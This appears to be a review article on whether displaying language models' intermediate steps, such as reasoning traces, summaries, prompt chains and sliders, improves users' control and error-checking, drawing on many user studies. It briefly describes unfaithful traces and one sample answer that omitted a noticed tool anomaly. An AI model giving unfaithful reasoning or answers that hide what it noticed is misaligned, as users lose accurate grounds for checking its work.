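# Showing users the intermediate steps of language model text generation: effects on control and verification

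## What intermediate steps are, and how control and verification are measured

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Chat products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. A user types a request and gets a finished text back, but the software also produces intermediate steps that it could display, such as likely words it didn't use, pages of written working, a plan, the results of separate stages, and a record of the searches it ran. Designers have two main reasons to show these steps. Users may be able to steer the final text by changing a step, and they may notice a mistake that isn't apparent in the final text. Researchers have tested both ideas with users and disagree about how much showing the steps helps with either.

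### How a model produces text

A language model generates text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. The model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given all the text so far. The software around it picks one, often by a weighted random draw, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The model thus supplies p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), the probability of token number t given the tokens before it, and the probability of a whole text is the product of these terms. The procedure never revises earlier tokens, so once "Tuesday" is in a sentence, every later token depends on it.

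A reasoning model works in the same way, except that its training has led it to write out its working, called the reasoning trace, before it answers. *Thinking Mode*, DeepSeek's guide for developers, describes a chain of thought followed by the final answer. The trace is already part of the text when the answer begins, so it can change the answer. However, some traces are not faithful, meaning that they do not reflect what actually determined the answer.

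Traces can also be long. OpenAI tells developers to expect anything from a few hundred tokens to tens of thousands, depending on the problem. At the usual rate of about three-quarters of an English word per token, a 20,000-token trace is about 15,000 words and takes roughly an hour to read, even if the answer is only one line.

### The kinds of step

Suppose a shop assistant in Britain asks a model to tell a customer, in one sentence, when to expect an order that leaves the warehouse on Thursday 30 April 2026 and takes three working days to arrive. The model writes, "Your order should arrive on Tuesday 5 May." This is wrong because Monday 4 May is a bank holiday, so the parcel will arrive on Wednesday 6 May. The table gives invented examples of what the shop assistant might see with each kind of step and with a post-hoc explanation, which is a justification that a model writes after the answer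 exists.

| What the software shows | What the assistant would see |
|---|---|
| Word probabilities and alternatives | At the word "Tuesday": Tuesday 71%, Wednesday 18%, Monday 8% |
| Reasoning trace | "Ships Thursday. Friday is one. Skip the weekend. Monday two, Tuesday three. Could that Monday be a holiday? The request doesn't mention one. Tuesday 5 May." |
| Trace summary | "Counted three working days from Thursday, leaving out the weekend." |
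| Stages of a prompt chain | Stage 1: ships 30 April, three working days. Stage 2: arrives 5 May. Stage 3: the sentence |
| Plan and assumptions | "Count three working days after 30 April, then write the sentence. Assumption: Monday 4 May is a working day." |
| Action log | Opened delivery calculator. Entered 30 April, 3 days, country: United States. Result: 5 May |
| Post-hoc explanation | "Tuesday is correct because it is the third working day after Thursday once you leave out the weekend." |

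The same mistake is easy to find in some rows and invisible in others. The probabilities show that the date is worth checking, but not why. The trace includes the doubt that would reveal the mistake, but in the middle of a paragraph that most people would skim. The trace summary, a shortened rewrite of the trace, omits that doubt. The plan makes the faulty assumption easy to see, if the model lists it.

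A prompt chain is a task that a designer has split into separate model calls, with later calls using the output of earlier ones. The assistant can change the output of each stage directly, which she can't do with the steps in the other rows. If she changes "5 May" to "6 May" after the second stage, the third call receives the corrected date.

An action log records which tools the software called, with what settings, and what came back. DeepSeek's guide contains a sample run in which a user asks for tomorrow's weather in Hangzhou. The model calls one tool for the date and another for the forecast, then reports cloud and 7 to 13 degrees. The user then asks about Guangzhou, about a thousand kilometres to the south, and the forecast tool returns the same result, because it is a stand-in that always returns one fixed line. Both final answers present the forecast as ordinary weather, though a user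 who compared them could notice the match. The trace for the second question notes that the result is the same as for Hangzhou, but the answer leaves this out. The log also shows that the model did call the tool for Guangzhou and had not simply repeated the earlier forecast.

A post-hoc explanation looks much like a trace summary, and readers can easily mistake one for the other. A summary condenses text that existed before the answer, while a post-hoc explanation is written after the answer to argue for it, so it cannot have influenced the answer. A different model can even write the explanation. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) used one DeepSeek model to answer exam questions and another to write the justifications.

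Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, distinguish the trace from the form in which an interface displays it. The same trace can appear as a single run of steps, as a plan followed by its execution, or as a series of smaller problems. They list 25 methods of getting a model to reason, including some that branch like a tree and some that alternate reasoning with actions. The inventors of these methods wanted more accurate models and judged nearly all the methods by how often the model got the right answer. Researchers only later asked whether people could use the steps to check anything.

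### What current products display

As of late 2026, the three best-known American developers do not show users the reasoning trace of their leading models. Anthropic, which makes Claude, states in its developer guide, *Thinking*, that any reasoning text its service returns is a summary written by a different model from the one answering. With the newest models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, developers get the summary only if they request it. According to Anthropic's help pages, people who use the Claude app with thinking switched on see a timer and an expandable "Thinking" section that contains a summary. The section sometimes ends early with a notice because Anthropic's safety systems have flagged something in the reasoning as potentially harmful.

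OpenAI also withholds the raw trace, but supplies a summary to developers who request one. Its documentation includes a sample for the question "What is the capital of France?" The answer is six words long. The summary is roughly seventy, most of them about keeping the reply brief and perhaps adding a hint of Parisian charm. The rest consists of statements that the capital is Paris, that this is well known, and that the city is known for its history, art and culture, none of which a reader could use to check the answer.

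Google's *Gemini thinking* describes a similar arrangement for the Gemini 3 series, which returns only the final output by default and includes "thought summaries" on request. Google recommends that developers read the summary when a result is not what they expected, because it can show how the model broke down the task and help them correct the request.

DeepSeek returns the full trace in a separate field alongside the answer. Many open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, also return it in full. *Reasoning Parser*, part of the manual for LightLLM (a program that runs such models), describes how DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3 write the trace as ordinary text between opening and closing markers, followed by the answer. Whoever runs the model can display, hide or alter that text.

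Anthropic first released Claude's thinking in raw form, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and gave as one reason that it made answers easier to understand and check. The company had moved to summaries by the Claude 4 models, according to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions*. Anthropic now says that summaries keep the benefits of thinking while preventing misuse. OpenAI began showing more of o3-mini's reasoning, still as a summary, after DeepSeek-R1 was released with a visible trace, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s o3-mini Model Reveals More of Its Thought Process Behind Responses*. Experiments with raw traces therefore test something that most users of ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini never see.

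Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek display text that serves as a report on the model's reasoning, but they don't support editing that text to change the answer. Developers who continue a conversation with Claude must send the thinking blocks back unchanged, and where the text was left out, Anthropic's servers ignore anything a developer writes in its place. Google also tells developers who manage the conversation history themselves not to modify the blocks. DeepSeek shows the full trace but discards it when the user sends a new message, unless the model has called a tool in between.

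Users have other ways to intervene. OpenAI lets developers send instructions while a response is still in progress. In 2025 it added an "Update" button to ChatGPT that lets users supply new context during slow tasks such as Deep Research, according to TechRadar's *You can now interrupt ChatGPT as it learns to take feedback*. On long jobs, some Claude models write short progress updates between tool calls. In one of Anthropic's samples, the model writes that it has found why an expired login token never gets refreshed and is about to edit a particular file. Such updates are the model's own description of its work, so they are weaker evidence of what it did than a log of its edits.

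Word probabilities are harder to get for reasoning models. Microsoft, which offers OpenAI's models through its cloud service, listed these probabilities as unsupported for the o-series, OpenAI's reasoning models of 2024 and 2025.

### Control, verification and three kinds of measure

Control, which many papers call steering, is the user's ability to move the output towards what they want. In verification, the user judges whether an output is correct and rests on acceptable assumptions. This includes error detection, which means noticing that an output or trace contains an error, and error localisation, which means identifying the step that contains it. The shop assistant, for example, might sense that Tuesday is too early without identifying the holiday as the cause. Localisation is awkward to study with natural mistakes because the researcher has to know where the error is, so Lim and colleagues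 planted exactly one error in each of their faulty traces.

Control often, but not always, depends on verification. The assistant can correct the date in the prompt chain only if she notices that it is wrong. She could make the sentence warmer or shorter, though, without checking any facts.

Researchers measure control and verification in three ways. They can ask people how much control they felt, how far they trust the model, and which interface they prefer. They can record what people do, such as how many edits they make, how long they read, or whether they accept an answer. Or they can measure how good the result is, by having independent judges rate the final text or by checking whether people accepted correct answers and rejected incorrect ones. Much of the disagreement in this field comes from treating one type of measure as a substitute for another.

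Users can feel in control and edit actively but still produce a wrong result. Imagine that the assistant edits the model's plan four times and rates her sense of control at six out of seven, but the sentence she sends the customer still promises Tuesday, so the customer waits at home on the wrong day. Behaviour is particularly easy to misread, since a long time spent on a trace may mean that the user was checking it carefully or that she found it confusing.

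### Ten answers, five of them right

A simple numerical example shows the difference between trust and good judgement. A model gives ten answers, five of them right. Two users decide which to accept, without knowing how many are wrong.

| | Trusting user | Sceptical user |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Answers judged correctly | 6 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
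| Wrong answers among those accepted | 4 of 9 (44%) | 2 of 6 (33%) |

The trusting user accepts nine of the ten answers, including all five right ones, and rejects one wrong one, so she judges six correctly. The sceptical user accepts six and judges seven correctly. If an interface made the sceptical user judge answers like the trusting one, a survey would show more trust even though the user's checking had become worse.

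Over-reliance means accepting a wrong answer. The trusting user does this on four of the five wrong answers and the sceptical user on two. A false alarm means reporting an error in a correct answer, and the sceptical user raises one. Appropriate reliance means accepting correct answers and rejecting wrong ones, so both kinds of mistake count against it. Someone who rejected all ten answers would never over-rely but would be right only five times.

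Papers divide the number of accepted wrong answers by different totals. Palod and colleagues call the share of accepted answers that are wrong "false trust" (the last row of the table), and the two users differ by 11 percentage points on this measure. Over-reliance, measured as the share of wrong answers that a user accepts, is 80% and 40% for the two users, a gap of 40 points from the same ten decisions.

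Calibration is how closely a person's confidence matches how often they are right. If both users say they are 90% sure of every judgement, the trusting one is overconfident by 30 points and the sceptical one by 20. A person can be well calibrated without being able to tell correct answers from wrong ones. Someone who judged each answer by flipping a coin and said they were 50% sure every time would be well calibrated.

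All these scores also depend on how often the model is right. Palod and colleagues deliberately made half the answers right, because a user who accepts everything from a nearly perfect model looks like an excellent judge. If the two users keep their habits but see a hundred answers, ninety of them right, the trusting user judges 92 correctly and the sceptical user only 78, because the sceptical user rejects 18 right answers. The order reverses once more than two-thirds of the answers are right. But the trusting user still accepts eight of the ten wrong answers, while the sceptical user accepts four, so the sceptical user is still the better checker if accepting a wrong answer does far more harm than needlessly rechecking a right one.

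## The view that editable steps give users control that chat lacks

The main way to fix a reply in a chat is to send another message and hope the next version is closer. Researchers who build tools with editable steps consider this imprecise. To change one decision, the user has to describe it in words, rely on the model to find the right part of its work, and then check that nothing else in the new reply has changed. If the decision were shown as a line of text, the user could edit that line and leave the rest alone.

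### Steering by typed messages

Kazemitabaar, Grossman and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Steering and Verification in AI-Assisted Data Analysis with Interactive Task Decomposition*, watched 15 people who regularly analyse data try to do it by chatting with ChatGPT. They ran this formative study to learn what users needed before building a tool. The analysts used Noteable, a plug-in that ran the code ChatGPT wrote and returned the results to the chat. Each spent about an hour thinking aloud while working on one of four tasks, such as cleaning up a survey of food choices or training a model to predict heart disease.

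The analysts typed 301 prompts in total. They used 106 to steer the model, 76 to look at part of the data, 57 to check a result, and 21 to ask for an explanation. Of the steering prompts, 36 corrected an assumption that the model had made on its own. For example, one analyst wanted each row assigned to several classes, but ChatGPT's code chose only the closest one. The analysts often had to infer such assumptions by reading the code.

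The chats also became long. An average session contained 20 replies, each averaging 24 lines of code and 134 words of interpretation, or nearly 500 lines and 2,700 words in an hour. People lost track of the conversation and asked for an undo button. There was none, so one analyst typed "undo the last step", and another told ChatGPT to "ignore the previous data cleansing steps and do it from scratch", which also discards the good steps.

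These figures describe what people typed, and Kazemitabaar and colleagues did not compare chat with anything else at this stage. The 36 corrections could count in favour of chat, since in each case the analyst had spotted the assumption and could say what was wrong with it. But users can't correct assumptions they don't notice, so the total leaves those out. The researchers concluded that software should show the model's assumptions and let people edit them directly. They built two tools that do this. Eighteen analysts found them easier to control than a chat tool but did not complete more tasks with them.

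Late corrections are also difficult for the models themselves. Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, gave 15 models the same tasks in two ways. One task asked how long a boy called Jay would need to have 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. In one version, the model received all of this in a single message. In the other, a second model played the user, first asking how long it would be before Jay was ready for the snowball fight, then revealing the remaining facts one message at a time. Across six kinds of task, the models averaged about 90% with the full instruction and 65% when it arrived in pieces. They tended to guess the missing facts, offer a complete solution too early, and keep relying on it after new facts had made it wrong.

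Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, repeated the comparison on five models, some of them newer, and found a gap in all five. The gap was 14 points for GPT-5.6 Luna, 16 for Grok 4.5 and 22 for Qwen3-14B, the largest of the five. None of these was among the strongest models by then, so the gap may well be narrower for the strongest ones.

They then tested whether the models' own earlier replies were partly to blame. They replayed almost 3,000 of the conversations with the user's messages unchanged, but replaced every earlier reply with the word "Acknowledged" and had the model write its last answer again. The average score rose from 55.0 to 57.7 out of 100, which closes only a small part of the gap. On tasks with a simple right or wrong result, 303 of 595 failures became successes, but 195 of 1,329 successes became failures. Earlier replies evidently contain useful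 work as well as mistakes, so removing all of them is a poor remedy.

Li and colleagues also replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations that had gone wrong. In 64% of them, at least one single replacement improved the result, and in two-thirds of those, more than one did so on its own. This is probably the best evidence from model behavior for letting users change a particular step, because it suggests that changing one reply often helps even when several have problems. But the 64% figure is generous, because the researchers tried every position and counted any success, whereas a user would have to know which reply to change. Simulated users also sent all the messages in both studies, so the results show how models respond to piecemeal instructions, but not how well real people would repair the conversations.

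### Why instructions are hard to write

People also struggle with the first message. In *Bridging the Gulf of Envisioning* (2023), Subramonyam and colleagues divide the difficulty into a capability gap (what can the model do?), an instruction gap (how should I ask for it?) and an intentionality gap (what should I expect back, and how will I judge it?). A person who has never seen a model merge a list of notes into a letter may not think to ask for that, however well she writes. The review *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) cites work by Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2023) in which users left necessary detail out of their prompts and got unsatisfactory results.

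Some writers avoid giving instructions. The software in *Choice Over Control* (2023) could continue a person's text with or without a typed instruction. Afterwards, 25 participants said they had not used instructions much, some because they weren't good at thinking of them. One "almost felt stressed trying to think of some instructions". Others found the automatic suggestions distracting too, so the complaint is partly about being interrupted while writing.

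A bad result from a prompt can have two quite different causes, and Vafa, Bentley and colleagues (2025), in *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable*, found a way to separate them. The model may be unable to produce what the user wants, or it may be able to and the user can't get it there. In their framework, the total shortfall is a sum:

(best possible result − result obtained) = (best possible result − best the model can produce) + (best the model can produce − result obtained)

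The last bracket is what the researchers call the steerability gap. To measure it alone, they had a model rewrite a news headline in a particular style, then asked people to steer the same model to the rewritten headline, so the target was certainly something the model could produce. Sixty-two people worked on 118 headlines with five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and had five attempts at each headline. Separate raters were very satisfied with the result only 17% of the time, and they judged the last attempt closer to the target than the first only about half the time, roughly the rate expected by chance.

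The rules made this harder than ordinary use, because participants could not type words that appeared only in the target headline, and all five models are now old. Even so, the lack of improvement from first attempt to last is striking, and the same team found it again in a larger study with image generators. In that study, a language model rewrote each person's first prompt without seeing the target or any of the images, and this produced 52% of the improvement that people made between their first and best attempts. About half of the apparent benefit of skilful revision could therefore have come from having several tries.

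These findings show that many people can't say in advance what they want or predict how rewording a prompt will change the output. The designers of step-based tools therefore tried giving them something concrete to change, but the findings don't show that visible steps would work better.

### How AI Chains works

*AI Chains* (Wu, Terry and Cai, 2022) introduced prompt chains that ordinary users can see and edit. In its running example, a user has to turn a reviewer's blunt feedback on Alex's presentation into a friendly paragraph with one to three suggestions for each problem. The reviewer wrote that the slides have too much text, the talk has no clear structure, and Alex doesn't engage with the audience. When the researchers put the whole task into one prompt, the model wrote an impersonal paragraph that lacked concrete suggestions for some of the problems.

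The chain divides the job into stages. A "split points" call receives the feedback and returns the three problems as a list. An "ideation" call then runs separately for each problem and returns suggestions, such as using more graphics for the crowded slides. Because the calls are separate, the suggestions for one problem can't influence those for another. Finally, a "compose points" call receives all the problems and suggestions and writes the friendly paragraph. This last call never receives the original feedback, so a complaint missed in the splitting stage won't reach the final paragraph unless the user adds it back to the list of problems. The user can do this before the later calls use the list.

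Users can intervene at three levels. They can rewrite the instruction for one stage, for example to ask for shorter suggestions. They can edit a stage's output, for example by replacing the suggestion "read outlines" with "emphasize main points". They can also change the chain itself by adding, removing or reconnecting stages. Two participants in the experiment each added a stage that sorts text into categories. One used it to check whether the paragraph had the right tone, and the other to check whether Alex could act on a suggestion.

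A user could in principle imitate these steps in a single text box, and one participant tried. They divided the feedback into problems, asked for suggestions on each, and kept everything in one long prompt. By the end they were "very nervous to edit anything" because they couldn't tell what a change would do to the rest. In the chain, each call receives only the text the designer routes to it, so a change to the suggestions about crowded slides can't affect the suggestions about structure.

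### The 20-person experiment

Wu and colleagues recruited 20 people at a large software company, including designers, linguists and data analysts. Half had never written a prompt. After a half-hour tutorial, each participant did one task twice, once with a ready-made chain and once with a plain interface, with the order balanced across participants. Some did the peer review task. The others made at least ten English–French flashcards for a trip to Paris. The flashcard chain listed types of interaction, wrote English sentences for each type, and then translated them. Both interfaces used the same version of Google's LaMDA model.

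| | Chain | Plain interface |
|---|---|---|
| *What people felt* (1 to 7) | | |
| Control | 6.2 | 4.5 |
| Help in thinking the task through | 6.0 | 3.6 |
| How well the result met the goal | 6.0 | 5.0 |
| *What people did* | | |
| Reran the model without editing anything | 36% | 51% |
| Refined the model's text, as a share of edits | 77% | 41% |
| Threw the model's text away, as a share of edits | 18% | 45% |
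| Average time | 14.6 min | 12.4 min |

The difference in time was too small to be reliable. Two people who had not taken part judged quality by comparing each participant's two results, without knowing which interface had produced which. One preferred the chained result in 17 of the 20 pairs (85%), and the other in 16 (80%).

The results for how participants felt, what they did and how their work was judged all agree, which is uncommon in this field. Participants' comments help explain why. Several used the stages the way programmers use small tests, to check one part at a time. They could see that a poor set of flashcards came from an irrelevant topic, such as education, and delete the topic before the model wrote sentences about it. Three liked being able to keep a stage they were happy with while they worked on the next. In the plain interface, five people strayed from the task. One was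 so curious about a sentence the model had written about a suspicious man that they started trying to get the model to write a story.

The plain interface was a single text box, modelled on OpenAI's GPT-3 playground, in which the user typed a prompt, pressed a button and saw the model's continuation appear in the same box. The researchers used a version of LaMDA that had not been trained for dialogue. The experiment therefore shows that people did better with a chain than with a 2022 text box. Citing it against modern chat goes beyond the evidence, because the experiment did not include a chat interface.

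### A chain that nobody sees

A more basic problem concerns the cause of the improvement. Suppose that the software had run all the calls out of sight and shown participants only the finished paragraph. The text might still have improved, because the model would have had an easier job at each stage. Wu and colleagues had no such condition. With one, they could have divided the total effect into two parts:

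(visible chain − single prompt) = (hidden chain − single prompt) + (visible chain − hidden chain)

The improvement from a single prompt to a visible chain combines the effect of splitting the task with the effect of letting people see and edit the stages. Only the second effect bears on whether visible steps give users control. Suppose raters scored the single-prompt text 5 out of 10, the hidden-chain text 7 and the visible-chain text 8. Two-thirds of the improvement would then come from splitting the task and have nothing to do with the user. The experiment measured only the total improvement, so the size of each effect is unknown, and people's edits could even have made the text slightly worse.

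Another part of the same paper suggests that splitting a task into steps helps a good deal even when users don't see or edit the steps. Wu and colleagues built a chain to repair the code for faulty charts. It described the chart in plain English, checked the description against design rules and then rewrote the code. Without any user edits, the chain identified the broken rule in all five charts tested and produced a useful repair for two, while single prompts reasoned correctly about one chart at most. The test was very small, and one of the researchers judged the results.

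This objection applies most strongly to the raters' preference for the chained texts, but it also applies to some of the behavioural results. People have less reason to discard a text or rerun the model if the text is already good, so better output could explain the shift from discarding texts to refining them. It could also have raised the ratings of control, since software that produces what users wanted is likely to feel controllable.

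However, splitting doesn't explain some of what participants did. One renamed a stage of the flashcard chain from "types of interactions" to "places where conversation might occur", and the final cards were grouped by airport, restaurant and street. Fifteen of the 20 suggested at least one change to the structure of their chain, and 11 got such a change working. If the chain had been hidden, they would have had nothing to rename or rearrange. The study demonstrates a form of control that the text box lacked, but it doesn't establish that using this control made the texts better.

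Splitting a task into steps has probably become less useful since 2022, relative to letting users see and edit those steps. Wu and colleagues designed their stages around the weaknesses of models at the time, which reasoned poorly over several steps, repeated themselves in long texts and reacted badly to small changes in a prompt. Developers have since trained models to follow instructions in conversation, and a reasoning model can break a task into parts in its trace before it answers. Dividing a peer review into three calls would presumably add much less now. In a sense, the leading chat products already provide the condition missing from the study, in which the model works through intermediate stages and the user gets the final text with at most a summary of how it came about. Since these products already include the benefit of splitting, the argument for editable steps has to rest on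 what people add by seeing and changing them.

Even with stronger models, some tasks still need the user's input. The flashcards were supposed to suit each traveller's own plans. A model can't know that someone has a nut allergy and is travelling with a toddler unless they say so, and seeing a list of interaction types that includes museums and nightclubs may remind them to. The model could also ask. Either way, the user has to give these details before the model writes the sentences, or they will have to correct the sentences one by one afterwards.

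### Sliders and menus instead of steps

If the trouble with chat is that people can't put their preferences into words, one solution is to make parts of the prompt adjustable rather than show users a plan or an unfinished draft. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) call this technique Malleable Prompting in *From Words to Widgets for Controllable LLM Generation*. In their example, a user asks for a funny blog post in three paragraphs that compares the price and hardware of two phones, with a table. The software turns "funny" into a slider, "3 paragraphs" into a counter, the aspects for comparison into drop-down menus, and the table into an on/off switch.

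For menus and counters the software just swaps words in the prompt. Sliders and switches work on the probabilities of the next word. At every word, the software has the model calculate the probabilities twice, once with "funny" in the prompt and once without it, and takes the difference as the effect of "funny" at that point. The slider multiplies that difference by a number, λ:

log p(word, adjusted) = log p(word without "funny") + λ × [log p(word with "funny") − log p(word without "funny")]

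At λ = 0 the request for humour has no effect, at λ = 1 the model writes as it normally would, and the slider goes up to 3. Suppose a comic word has a probability of 1% without "funny" in the prompt and 4% with it, a fourfold increase. At λ = 2 the software applies that increase twice, which gives 16%, and at λ = 0.5 the word gets 2%. The software then rescales all the probabilities so that they add up to 100%. The user can therefore make the text a bit less funny by moving the slider, without having to put the amount into words.

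The user can also click on a slider to highlight the words it encouraged or discouraged. Zhang and colleagues tested these highlights by moving the sliders and checking how the words' probabilities changed. The probabilities of highlighted words moved in the predicted direction 81% of the time, compared with 67% for words without a highlight, so the highlights are informative but far from exact.

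Twelve people who used language models daily tried both the system and an ordinary chat interface. They reproduced an email or explanation as closely as they could, then revised it to match two further versions. Each version had four target features, such as a formal tone or a particular audience. People achieved an average of 3.61 features with the widgets and 3.31 with chat. The difference in how much control they felt was much larger, with average ratings of 6.25 out of seven for the widgets and 4.08 for chat. The raters did not know which interface had been used, although one rater did most of the scoring and a second reviewed it.

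The test favored the widgets in some ways. The researchers drew the target features from the same list of preference types that guided the widgets' design, and participants could not edit the text by hand, which is how many people would fix the last wrong phrase in an email. The technique also needs access to word probabilities during generation, so the researchers ran both interfaces on Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, which may have handicapped chat. One participant who asked for a shorter text in the chat condition complained, "I wanted 50%, but it compressed to 20%."

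Qwen3-8B is poor at revising text to an exact length. *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on writing tasks with requirements that a program could check. After every draft, the program listed the remaining errors, such as how many words to add or delete, and the model could revise up to eight times. Qwen3-8B hit an exact word count while keeping certain words and phrases in 9.6% of cases, compared with 99.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 99.0% for Claude Opus 5. The widgets' seven-point advantage over chat might shrink considerably, or vanish, with a model that can shorten a text by half when asked.

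### The case for plain chat

In tests by Jiang and colleagues, average success across all three kinds of requirement ranged from 17.4% for the weakest model to 99.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A weak model can fail to fix a mistake even when given a perfect description of it, so some of the frustration that researchers recorded in earlier chat studies was probably with the models rather than with typed corrections. Developers may also be able to train models to handle piecemeal instructions better. *Found in Conversation* (2026) presents a way for models to teach themselves to close the gap.

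Users can already work around part of that gap without new software. A person who has worked out what she wants after ten messages can put all of it in one message in a new chat. This recreates the condition in which the models in Laban and Hayashi's study scored 90%. She can also ask the model for a plan or a list of assumptions before it starts, and type corrections. This gives her much of what an editable plan offers, but she has to remember to ask and then trust the model to follow the corrected version.

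Chat also requires no learning and places no limit on what a user can ask for. Nine of the 20 people in the AI Chains experiment found the chains more complex and harder to learn, even after the tutorial. Four couldn't tell how a change to one entry would affect the final result, a problem people also have with prompts. Three preferred the plain text box for trying things out. Of the 12 people who tested Malleable Prompting, eight preferred ordinary prompting for simple, well-defined tasks, although 11 preferred the widgets for writing where style mattered.

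*DimSteer* (Mallavarapu and Gu, 2026) shows more clearly that ease of use and a sense of control can differ. Its software generates 30 versions of a text, finds the main ways the model's internal activity differs between them, and offers up to three of these differences as sliders with labels such as "Formality" or "Vividness". Sixteen people revised short texts with the sliders and with a chat interface on the same small model. The sliders cut the average time per task from 5.7 minutes to 3.2, and all 16 people found them less mentally demanding. But only nine felt more in control with the sliders than with chat, and the other seven felt the opposite. Eight would choose the sliders for their own writing and eight would choose chat. One who favoured chat said, "I have the freedom to explain what exactly I want."

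Different rules in the two studies may explain why this split contrasts with the large rise in felt control that Zhang and colleagues reported. People using Malleable Prompting could still write and rewrite the prompt around the widgets. Mallavarapu and Gu told participants to rely on the sliders, although the full software accepts typed requests too, and several participants asked for that combination. Perhaps people feel more in control when widgets or sliders supplement typed requests than when they replace them. Neither study can settle this, since they also differed in the type of slider and in how they measured felt control. Mallavarapu and Gu had nobody else judge the finished texts, so we don't know whether the time saved affected quality.

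The same study provides the best argument against relying on chat alone. All 16 participants agreed that the sliders offered changes they wanted to make, and 15 said they would not have thought to ask for them in a prompt. One wanted a description of a storm to feel more uncomfortable but had no word for this until they found a slider labelled "Dissonance". People may overstate such discoveries once they see an option, but participants had written down what they meant to change before they saw the sliders, and some then recognised something they had failed to name.

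Strong models offer limited help here. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 scored almost perfectly in tests where a program found every fault and reported it exactly. The 15 data analysts had no such program and had to find the model's assumptions by reading its code. If an analyst overlooks an assumption, even the best model will have no correction to follow.

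## The view that visible reasoning persuades more than it informs

Some researchers expect that showing users how a model reached its answer will mainly make the answer more convincing, whether or not it is right. Seeing the steps could still help users notice an assumption they would otherwise overlook.

### The argument

The first premise is that people treat fluent, orderly reasoning as evidence that an answer is right. A trace that counts off the working days to a delivery date looks like careful work, and careful work is usually right. The other premises are that most readers can't or don't check the reasoning, and that a language model can write fluent reasoning for a wrong answer about as easily as for a right one. If these premises are true, showing the reasoning will lead people to accept more wrong answers as well as more right ones. The argument applies whether or not the trace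 is faithful, since an accurate record of bad reasoning could be just as convincing.

Researchers can test this by comparing two numbers: R, the share of right answers that people accept, and W, the share of wrong answers that they accept. Reasoning that only persuades raises both by about the same amount, while reasoning that informs widens the gap between them. When half the answers are right,

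accuracy = 50% + (R − W) / 2

If half of a model's answers are right, a user who accepts 60% of the right answers and 50% of the wrong ones judges 55% of all answers correctly. If a reasoning trace raises both acceptance rates by 15 percentage points, the user still judges 55% correctly. If it raises only the acceptance rate for right answers, the user judges 62.5% correctly.

When most of a model's answers are right, persuading users to accept them improves the users' accuracy, even if the explanations don't help them spot errors. This made some early research on explanations look more encouraging than it was.

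### Why early explanations seemed to help

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) reviewed eight studies in which people made decisions with the help of an AI system that explained its recommendations. The explanations had improved people's decisions, but in every study the AI would have done better alone, so anything that made people defer to it would have raised their scores. In one study, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51% of the time unaided and 75% with the AI's help, while the AI was right 87% of the time.

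Bansal and colleagues therefore ran experiments in which the AI was about as accurate as the participants. Participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions like those used in American law school admissions. Each condition had about 100 participants. Some saw the AI's answer with a confidence score, and others also saw an explanation. The explanation highlighted influential words in the reviews, while for the logic questions it was a short argument that one of the researchers had prepared, partly from an exam guide.

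The explanations did not reliably improve accuracy on any of the three tasks. With beer reviews, people were right 89% of the time with the confidence score alone and 88% when they also saw an explanation of the AI's answer. On the beer reviews and logic questions, explanations made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong.

Book reviews were an exception, since explaining the AI's answer raised accuracy by about five points on the reviews it got wrong. Most people could judge those reviews correctly on their own, so they may have noticed the AI's obvious mistakes and learned to rely on it less. This fits the argument that visible reasoning does harm mainly where readers can't see the mistake themselves.

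### Explanations from language models

Later studies showed people paragraphs written by language models instead of highlighted words. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, asked 80 people to judge claims that other people had written to fool readers. One group had no help and another read an explanation from ChatGPT. When ChatGPT was right, people who read its explanation were right 87% of the time, compared with 61% for people without help. When ChatGPT was wrong, they were right 35% of the time, compared with 49% for people without help.

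This comparison probably overstates the effect of the explanations, because the group without help did not see ChatGPT's verdict either. Some people might have followed a verdict of "false" just as readily without an explanation. People who read the explanations were also faster than people who read Wikipedia passages, taking about a minute per claim instead of two and a half, and were about as accurate overall (74% versus 73%).

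In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested how explanations affect people's agreement with an assistant's answers. They gave 308 people eight hard yes-or-no questions with answers from an invented assistant that was right half the time. Without an explanation or links to sources, people agreed with 67.2% of the right answers and 78.2% of the wrong ones. Adding a one-paragraph explanation raised these figures to 78.2% and 82.8%. Participants rated the justifications for right and wrong answers almost identically, at 5.52 and 5.51 out of seven.

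The ratings are strong evidence that people could not tell a good explanation from a bad one. Their decisions are less clear evidence, because agreement rose more for right answers than for wrong ones. Average accuracy across both rose from 44.5% to 47.7%. This was still below the 50% expected from guessing because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong.

Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, asked 320 participants to predict whether a student had passed a course or whether someone earned above a certain amount. Every participant saw GPT-4o's prediction, either alone or with an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. Explanations made people follow the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong, and accuracy did not reliably change. This is close to what the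 argument predicts. The researchers had also expected more persuasive explanations to lower accuracy, but they did not.

### How much readers can check

A longer explanation can be more convincing just because of its length. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked people to estimate the chance that a model's answer was right. Each answer came with a long explanation, a short one, or only a phrase such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]". People were more confident in answers with longer explanations, but they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

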